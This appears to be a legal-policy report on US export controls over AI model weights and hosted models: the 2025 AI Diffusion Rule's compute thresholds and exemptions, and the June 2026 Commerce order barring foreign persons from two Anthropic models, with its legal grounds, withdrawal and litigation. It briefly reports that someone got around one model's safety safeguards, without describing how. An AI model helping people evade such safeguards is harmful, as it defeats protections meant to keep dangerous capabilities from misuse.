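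The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's legislative tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate then referred the bill to its Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. In June 2026, Lawler filed an amendment to add the bill's text to the annual defense bill (US House of Representatives, 2026). The following month, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a plan to add three other export-control measures, the AI Overwatch, Match and Chip Security Acts. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills but had not released the final text, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law.

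## The 2025 license requirement for model weights and its rescission

BIS already had the power to require licenses for copies of model weights, although Congress has not yet given it power over remote access. It introduced the requirement in January 2025 in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. The rule still matters because it is BIS's most detailed account of which weights it would control and who could see them. It was also formally in effect for 22 months, so some companies may have broken it without noticing.

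### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of a closed AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns in training, or its weights in the broad sense. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Companies had to count the operations for the main training run and any later fine-tuning, but not for collecting and preparing the data.

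BIS used a simple layer of *N* weights to show how to count training operations. Running one training example through the layer takes *N* multiplications and *N* additions, or 2*N* operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes another 4*N*, so training on *D* examples takes 6*ND* operations. Engineers use the same formula as a rough estimate for a whole language model, with *D* as the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model that uses a trillion weights for every word-piece and trains on 17 trillion word-pieces needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold.

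Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote, and BIS had a rule for this too. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well. For example, if a new model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on text from an unpublished in-house model that had taken 7 × 10²⁵, the total would be at least 1.3 × 10²⁶. ECCN 4E091 would then cover the new model even though its own training run was well under the threshold.

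BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It also worried that a single theft could be impossible to reverse, since anyone with the weights could copy them and send them anywhere.

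The rule also covered weights made abroad. If a French company trained a model above the threshold in France on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR, even if no American had worked on them. BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

BIS wrote in the 2025 rule that people abroad could keep using even the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". This position is more consistent with BIS's earlier cloud opinions than with the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

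### Open models and models built on them

ECCN 4E091 did not cover weights that a developer had published. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. One benefit it named was that small independent groups could study their safety. It made no similar allowance for outside researchers who wanted to examine closed models.

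BIS also wanted to exclude closed models that were no better than the best open one, since an adversary would gain little by stealing them. Its explanation described these as models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but Note 2 to the entry based the exclusion on training operations rather than ability. A closed model was outside the entry if it was trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods.

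These two tests can give different answers. A company whose private methods were much better than the published ones might train a model that beat every open model while using fewer than *F* operations, and Note 2 would exclude that model. A wasteful developer could use more than *F* operations on a mediocre model and need a license. To find out whether its model was covered, a company had to rely on BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

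Note 1 dealt with closed models built on open ones. They were outside the entry as long as the developer's extra training stayed within an allowance. BIS set the allowance at the larger of two figures: 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and 25 percent of the operations "defined in Note 2". (BIS's explanation put the first figure at 2 × 10²⁵, but the text of the entry is what counts.)

Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, adds 5 × 10²⁵ of its own and keeps the result private. It is tempting to take 25 percent of the open model's total, which is 10²⁶, and conclude that the company is well within the allowance. But the 25 percent is a share of *F*, and *F* may be much lower than the number of operations the open model's developer actually used. The allowance is the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and *F*/4:

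| *F* | Allowance for extra training | Does 4E091 cover the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.75 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | No, because the company has not exceeded the allowance |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | No |

The company is therefore safe if *F* is at least 2 × 10²⁶. If *F* is lower, Note 2 does not help either, because the new model's total of 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations exceeds *F*.

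The entry also has a *Technical* Note 2, which defines "operations", and a company might argue that Note 1 referred to that definition and so to the model's own total. This reading seems weaker, because BIS's explanation used "Note 2" for the exclusion. In a separate limit on fine-tuning for approved data centers, BIS also expressly based the 25 percent on "the original AI model", which suggests it would have been equally explicit in Note 1 if it had meant the model's own total.

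### Who needed a license

A company needed a license to export these weights to any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. The requirement also covered deemed exports, so a company needed a license to show the weights to a Canadian trustee in San Francisco unless an exemption applied.

The rule distinguished 19 listed places from the rest of the world. The list consisted of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and eleven countries in western and northern Europe. It did not include India, Israel, Poland or Switzerland.

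BIS described its policy on license applications in two ways. In one passage it said it would presume denial for every application involving these weights, to ensure close scrutiny. In another it said it would presume approval for the listed countries and denial for the rest. The regulation itself set a presumption of denial for end users "headquartered" outside the list and did not mention approval. These provisions were not written for individuals such as a trustee, who has no headquarters. BIS would presumably have looked at her nationality instead, favoring a Canadian over an Indian.

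### The exemption for permanent employees

Without an exemption, an American AI company would have needed licenses for many of its own engineers. BIS therefore exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of entities headquartered in a listed country, or with an ultimate parent there. The exemption is in section 742.6(a)(13), reproduced in AGORA's archived copy of the amendments, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

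Because the United States was on the list, a company in San Francisco could show its weights to a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff without a license under this rule, but not to a Canadian trustee. The exemption is evidence that BIS thought showing weights to a foreign national could be a deemed export, since otherwise nobody would have needed it.

BIS defined "permanent regular employee" by reference to section 734.20 of the EAR, the same test that foreign organizations apply to their own staff. The person must have either a job lasting at least a year or a long-term, full-time and exclusive contract. For a contract worker, the organization must also set the worker's duties and schedule and obtain a signed non-disclosure agreement.

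A trustee meets neither test. She has no job at the company, and she could hardly act as a check on it if it set her duties and schedule. A non-employee director fails both tests for much the same reason.

A part-time advisor on a contract does not qualify because she does not work full time. The full-time condition applies only to contract workers, so a company could perhaps have avoided it by employing her directly for one day a week, on terms lasting more than a year. BIS might have objected that the job was permanent in name only. Employing her would also have let the company dismiss someone whose value lay in telling it unwelcome things.

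A seconded evaluator's status is harder to settle. Suppose METR sends an Indian citizen on its staff to work inside an AI company for six months. She is not the company's employee, and she cannot easily qualify as its contract worker. Section 734.20 allows a staffing agency to supply a contract worker only if the agency has no other role in the work, but METR still directs her work and sends her to carry out its own evaluation.

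The exemption did not require the employer to be the company showing the weights. Read literally, it covered the evaluator because she was a permanent employee of METR, which is headquartered in the United States. But that reading would also have covered a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a San Francisco bakery, which BIS cannot have intended. A more sensible reading is that the person had to receive the weights as part of her job. That would include METR's evaluator but exclude the bakery employee, as well as a trustee whose full-time job was as a professor at an American university.

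The company could have strengthened its case by giving access to METR as an organization and letting METR assign its own staff. METR is not a foreign person, so giving it access would not have been an export, and METR would then have released the weights to its own permanent employee. BIS does not appear to have ruled on any of these readings. If BIS had required the evaluator to work for the AI company, she would have had to give up her independence to qualify.

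### License Exception AIA

The only license exception for these weights was Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It allowed exports to entities headquartered in a listed country, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, unless the entities were located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The weights also had to stay in a facility that met strict security conditions.

An individual trustee does not obviously count as an "entity", and she has no parent company, so AIA was a poor fit for her even if she was Canadian. A British government institute could more plausibly have used it, because nothing in the provision on weights excluded governments. The institute would still have had to satisfy the security conditions, which BIS wrote for data centers. According to AGORA's copy, they required:

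- a yearly audit by an accredited outside assessor, a server area without windows, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- dedicated machines for the weights that held no other organization's data
- vetting of everyone with unescorted access to the data center, which ruled out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country

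The vetting condition depended on a person's work history, so it could exclude a naturalized US citizen who had once served in the Russian army.

The facility also had to limit how fast information could leave through every interface to the weights. Any interface fast enough to extract the weights within six months had to be narrow and carefully reviewed. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, and six months is about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, so the threshold for such a model is roughly 127,000 bytes per second. An evaluator's tool that records raw activations from one layer, at 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, would exceed that threshold at just over six tokens per second. Evaluators who wanted to study a model's internal activity in bulk would therefore have had to work through a tightly restricted interface.

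The table sets out how the rule would probably have treated several people who wanted direct access to a covered model's weights.

| Person | Employee exemption | License Exception AIA |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineer on the company's permanent staff in San Francisco | Yes | Not needed |
| Canadian trustee in San Francisco | No | Probably not, as she is not an entity |
| Indian advisor in San Francisco on a part-time contract | No | No |
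| Indian employee of METR working at the company | Probably, as METR's employee | Unclear, but METR itself needs no exception |
| British government tester visiting San Francisco | Arguably, as the institute's permanent employee | Possibly, through the institute |
| The same tester in London | No, because sending weights abroad is an ordinary export | Yes, if the institute's facility qualifies |

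### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, the Commerce Department issued a press release that called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told staff not to enforce it. BIS planned to formalize the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

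Commerce wrote in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. "Initiated" was more accurate. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the rescission was subject to the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before the rule can take effect. On May 12, 2026, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final, so Commerce had nothing to submit. But it found that the decision not to enforce was final and was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it.

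Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted that agencies may choose which cases to pursue, but it contrasted Commerce's action with one it had considered in an earlier decision, the Education Department's one-year pause on penalties for missed student loan payments. During that pause, payments remained due and interest kept accruing. Commerce had gone further by treating the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements as if they no longer existed.

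GAO's more important finding for a company sharing weights with an overseer was that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finished rescinding it. GAO's view does not bind a court and did not make Commerce start enforcing the rule, but it made it harder for a company to argue that the press release had abolished the license requirement.

Commerce formally rescinded the rule six months later. BIS's November 15 announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the new measure as a rule on chips in foreign data centers and mentioned neither model weights nor the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS filed the measure for public inspection on November 16 and that it took effect when published on November 19.

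BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule", according to its summary. That description covers ECCN 4E091, and BIS amended the part of the EAR that contains the control list, but the summary does not name the entry. A company's lawyer should therefore check the amending instructions, which make the actual changes to the regulations, and the current control list for the entry and its cross-references. The summary lists several new controls on chips and none on weights. BIS is taking comments for 60 days from publication and could still revise the measure.

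### Releases made while the rule was in effect

Suppose that in September 2025 a company without a license showed a British director in San Francisco the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and that no exclusion for open or comparable models applied. The director was not an employee, and AIA did not clearly cover him. If GAO was right about the rule's status, the company probably broke the rule.

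Repealing a regulation does not ordinarily excuse earlier violations. The usual time limit for federal penalties is five years, so a later administration could in theory bring a case until September 2030. The May 2025 press release did not rule out enforcement by future officials.

A case like this still seems very unlikely to succeed. Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, two days after Commerce said it would not enforce the rule, so they never had reason to expect enforcement while the requirement applied. A court would probably be reluctant to punish a company for relying on that public statement, especially since BIS has now confirmed that the rule "has never been enforced". A company that showed weights to an overseer after GAO's decision in May 2026 has a slightly weaker argument because it could have known that the rule was still in effect, although Commerce had not changed its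 enforcement policy.

The press release protected companies only from the AI Diffusion Rule, so a company cannot rely on it if sharing weights violated another control, such as a restriction on military end users. A company that gave foreign overseers direct access to weights in this period should keep a record of who accessed which model and how many operations the model's training took. An investor or buyer might later ask the company to confirm that it complied with export law, and the number of operations could show that it never needed a license.

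### The trouble with counting operations

BIS used the number of training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model could do. Developers plan this number before training starts, so they can tell by then whether they will need a license. The measure also avoids the need to agree on which tests best reveal a dangerous ability.

BIS justified using computation as a proxy for ability by citing a consensus that more computation goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". But developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS acknowledged that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because their developers had private methods that achieved more with the same computation. If a new method lets a developer reach the same ability with a third of the operations, a model that would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations needs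 only 4 × 10²⁵ and falls outside the entry.

A developer with methods that good could have shown a foreign trustee the weights of a leading model without a license under this rule, but it would first have had to check whether training data from older models put the total above the threshold.

Only the developer could have made that calculation reliably. An outside evaluator would have needed the company's figures to know whether a model was covered, including figures for any older models used to generate training data.

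A lower threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, would have covered many weaker models, including some that foreign developers already offered, which is why BIS had rejected one. It would also have missed some of the strongest models. If *F* was 1.5 × 10²⁶ and a company used private methods to train a better model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, Note 2 would still have excluded that model because it used fewer than *F* operations.

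To cover a model like that, BIS would have had to control models by capability, and it said it would consider better measures as they became available. Under such a rule, a company would have to test a model before it knew whether the weights needed a license. Outside evaluators are some of the people best able to run those tests, and the company might not yet know whether it could show them the weights. It could start with hosted access, but evaluators sometimes need the weights themselves to find out what a model can do.

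## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

BIS never enforced its 2025 license requirement for model weights. In June 2026, it enforced a control on AI models through a private letter to one company. The letter had no threshold for training operations and no exemption for permanent employees. The Commerce Department withdrew the letter's requirement after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

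### What the June 12 letter required

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was for selected organizations. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

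Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he told the company to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in San Francisco. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

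Officials issued the order after a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a finding Anthropic considered minor. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

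Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", and Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that it limited access to US citizens. But the letter used the term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders. A Canadian trustee with a green card could therefore lawfully have kept using both models in San Francisco if Anthropic had been able to keep them available to her.

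The letter also covered exports to "any destination worldwide". If using a hosted model counts as an export, as Commerce assumed, Anthropic needed a license before a US citizen living in London could log in from home.

The license requirement applied to the models themselves. Lutnick did not mention test results, risk reports or other documents about the models in his main sentence. A foreign trustee could therefore presumably read those documents on the same terms as before, but she could not check them by trying the models herself.

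### How an is-informed letter works

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports based on who will receive an item and how they will use it. These restrictions usually apply only if the exporter knows of a prohibited use or user. Exporters often have no way of knowing this, but BIS may have intelligence about it, so several sections let BIS "inform" a company that a transaction carries an unacceptable risk. The company then needs a license regardless of what it knew before, even if the item is not on the control list.

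BIS has mostly used these letters for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually concern specific counterparties, stay private and often come before a broader public rule. The Anthropic letter applied to every foreign person.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the procedure before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, testifying that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. If Anthropic had applied for a license for a British evaluator, the application could therefore have gone to three departments that had no formal part in creating the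 requirement.

A committee member asked whether the order had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and is also part of the Commerce Department.

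### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), and a rule about foreign military intelligence, 15 CFR 744.22(b). An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Congress did authorize letters in section 4817. In the text FindLaw publishes, the Secretary of Commerce may impose interim controls, for example by telling a particular company that its exports now need a license. But this power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the President to identify that technology in coordination with several departments.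 The process must consider how effective controls would be and include a public comment period.

Commerce has not shown that it put either model through this process. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had complied and, if not, on what basis it could skip the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kessler's later testimony about is-informed letters in general does not answer this, because the statute, not BIS's ordinary practice, sets the steps in section 4817.

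The government could reply that interim controls would be pointless if it had to wait for public comments before using them. That argument has some force, but "interim" can also refer to the time between identifying a technology and publishing detailed regulations. BIS could also point out that in 2018 it asked for public comments on controlling artificial intelligence as an emerging technology, but that request covered a whole field and did not identify these two models, which did not yet exist. On the text alone, the challengers seem to have the stronger argument.

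The Bureau of Industry and Security created the military-intelligence rule in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, and can send a letter under it without asking for comments. The rule covers any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, so it did not matter that neither model was on the control list.

The restrictions in section 744.22, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, concern military-intelligence bodies of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and of countries in two further groups that include Iran and North Korea. Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce had used such a rule against all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

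Commerce can answer that items reach China through other countries, so a rule about Chinese military intelligence can justify requiring a license for Canada or South Korea. That argument fits a particular reseller with Chinese connections, but it is much harder to apply to a British government institute or Anthropic's own engineers. The letter would have been stronger if Lutnick had explained why he thought diversion through them was likely.

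Both grounds also require an item and an export. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. By definition, technology must be needed to develop, produce or use an item, but Lutnick did not identify any item for which the models were needed. If using a hosted model is not a release, the order applied to little of what most users did. It had a stronger legal basis for anyone who received the weights, including an outside evaluator with a copy.

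### Whether the order was justified

The best argument for the order is that a capability is hard to take back once an adversary has it. Hoefer argues that by the time the government can show that a model adds something new, it may be too late to act. Loveless, an export lawyer, made a similar case for Commerce's procedure in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describing a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, in which "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later".

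Albergotti reported, citing one source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the administration was also concerned about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the military-intelligence finding a factual basis.

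Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". He also noted that, according to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If that is right, the letter was less abrupt than it looked. Anthropic gives a different account of how serious the problem was.

These arguments explain the speed of the order better than its breadth. If officials were worried about one group in China, they could have named China and the partners they suspected. Commerce might answer that a narrow order would be hard to enforce for Fable 5, because users of a public service can easily hide where they are. That is a reasonable point about anonymous customers, but it does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could identify. Rozenshtein noted that barring them could keep out some of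 the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Critics also objected that Commerce had not explained its concerns. Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter did not identify the military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. The House members asked for the factual basis, the tests behind it and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other models, including ones anyone could download, had similar abilities. Dawn reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had by then signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

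Hoefer distinguishes a policy that restricts a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do from one that restricts any model with a sensitive ability. The availability of comparable models matters only under the first policy. Anthropic assumed that policy when it argued in its defense that other public models could find the same flaws. Under the second, that argument would be irrelevant, but nearly every leading model could need a license.

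Commerce has not published which policy it follows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models, as Hoefer observes, but no public standard links a test result to a restriction. An overseer therefore cannot predict from an evaluation whether a similar order will cover the model. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

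### Whom the June 26 letter freed

Lutnick wrote again two weeks later, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, removed the license requirement for providing Mythos 5 to the organizations in an annex and "their foreign national employees", and to "Anthropic's foreign national employees".

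Semafor reported that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so an Indian engineer at Anthropic could now work on Mythos 5, the more powerful model, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards.

Whether an individual qualified depended on employment. The quoted passage does not define "employee", and Lutnick did not repeat the "permanent regular employee" test from the AI Diffusion Rule, so a foreign national on a six-month employment contract probably qualified. A trustee did not qualify, however long she had served, because she was not an employee. The table applies the letter to several people who might have wanted to use Mythos 5.

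| Person | License still needed after June 26? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer employed by Anthropic | No | Anthropic's foreign employees were exempt |
| Canadian trustee in San Francisco on a visa | Yes | Not an employee |
| British non-employee director in London | Yes | Not an employee, and outside the United States |
| Indian advisor in San Francisco on a part-time consulting contract | Yes | A consultant is not ordinarily an employee |
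| Indian employee of METR in San Francisco | Yes, unless METR was on the list | Only listed organizations' foreign employees were exempt |
| British government tester | Yes, unless the institute was on the list | Reports described the listed organizations as American |
| US citizen on the board, in San Francisco | No | The June 12 letter had never covered her |

The trustee might also have worked at a listed bank. Read literally, the exemption covered her as the bank's employee and did not limit what she could use the model for. But Lutnick had approved the bank as a trusted partner and had said nothing about Anthropic's trustees. It would have been safer for her to use the model only for the bank's work, and to ask Commerce before using it to oversee Anthropic.

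An American evaluator such as METR was better placed than a foreign one because Anthropic did not need a license to give METR's US citizens and green-card holders access inside the United States. METR could have assigned only those staff to Mythos 5, but they would have had to work without their foreign colleagues' help, which could matter a lot in a small team.

A US company with an entirely American staff, all working in the United States, had never needed a license. Anthropic had nevertheless switched the models off for every customer, and after June 26 it restored Mythos 5 only to the organizations Commerce had approved. As a result, even companies that needed no license could not use Mythos 5 unless they were on Commerce's list, although the list legally mattered only for foreign offices and foreign employees.

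Reddie thought the letter did little to settle the deeper questions about using export controls in this way. The letter explicitly refers to deemed exports, which suggests that Commerce still thought it could require a license for access by a foreign national in the United States.

### What happened to foreign testers

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of an overseer that the order shut out. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

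The British government then asked the White House for an exemption but heard there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The June 26 letter does not seem to have helped Britain, since the organizations it freed from the order were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

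Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order blocked this access too, days later. It argues that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared AI crisis. Excluding them also seriously harms the United States if foreign testers find problems that American testers miss.

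No public account appears to describe a foreign trustee, director or advisor losing access to either model. Such people mostly work from reports and briefings, so the order may have made little difference to them. Anthropic has not published any license application on an overseer's behalf. The order lasted less than three weeks, so an application might not have been decided before it ended.

The institute's position did not fully return to normal afterwards. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the institute for testing, although similar US organizations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

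Commerce had withdrawn the June order by then, and no new license requirement for Mythos 5.1 is publicly known. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another order, but it may also have had commercial or practical reasons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute saw the decision as the start of a trend, since Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If he is right, a foreign institute could lose early access even when export law allows it.

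### The withdrawal

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on both models for everyone. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that a license was "no longer required", including for deemed exports. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public on July 1.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its ...". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also reported that Commerce kept the power to pull back access.

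Spencer Fane criticized the letter because it gave no criteria for imposing the requirement again and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had a client with an interest in the matter, but the criticism seems fair. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are also secret. Anthropic has said it will give the government access to models before release, but it has not published any limit on who else may see them. A foreign trustee who expects to test the next model before launch should ask whether the company has promised the government anything that would prevent this.

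### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that had been using Fable 5 to build software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23, while the order was in force. Some of the company's developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction.

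Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under laws including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency statute behind most US sanctions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes the complaint). This framing was sensible because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the statute that lets courts review federal agencies. Showing that a decision was unreasonable is therefore not enough, and a challenger generally has to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

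Legion also argued that no existing control classification covered access to hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. This argument is weak on its own, because an is-informed letter can apply to an item that is not on the control list. It is stronger if Legion meant that hosted access was not an export of any item, listed or not.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question or on Commerce's legal authority.

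Legion might have been able to continue the litigation, because courts sometimes decide a dispute after the government has backed down if the government could easily do the same thing again, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to do so. But Legion was a small company whose software was working again, so it had little reason to pay for more litigation.

A victory for Legion might not have settled the legal position of foreign overseers in the United States. Legion's developers used Fable 5 in Canada, which raised a question about ordinary exports, while a Canadian trustee in San Francisco raises one about deemed exports, which are defined differently. A judge could have ruled for Legion on grounds that also helped the trustee, for example by holding that hosted use transfers no item. But she could also have ruled only that the military-intelligence rule did not justify an order covering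 Canada.

### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the order raised the same free-speech problem as the 1990s export controls on encryption software. EFF had challenged those controls on behalf of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code. The case helped establish the idea that code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

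A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, finding that the government was unlawfully requiring permission before speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that what the code does can help justify regulating it. These precedents therefore help EFF, but they are weaker than the slogan suggests.

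Applying them to AI models is also difficult. Bernstein wanted to publish code that other people could read and discuss, whereas Anthropic had not published Fable 5's weights, and people don't read weights for the ideas in them. The government can argue that it restricted a tool because of what the tool could do, not because of any message. A court might well accept this argument for weights but be less sure about hosted use, in which the user asks questions and receives text.

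Americans also have some right to receive information, including from abroad. Foreign nationals living in the United States have free-speech rights of their own, but those outside the country ordinarily do not. A Canadian trustee in San Francisco would therefore have a stronger First Amendment claim than a British tester in London, though it is uncertain whether either could use the amendment to demand access to a particular model.

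EFF's most persuasive argument was that the order lacked standards. Courts are especially suspicious when an official can require permission for speech without clear criteria or a deadline, and Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for lifting the requirement. But this argument works only if providing the model counts as speech. EFF also accepted that the real risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited regulation.

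It also suggested that the government might be punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A court had already blocked a separate Pentagon sanction against the company while litigation continued. To make the same argument against the export order, a challenger would need evidence that Lutnick had the same motive. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way, which supports the suspicion. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that month at the government's request, so officials were not concerned only about Anthropic.

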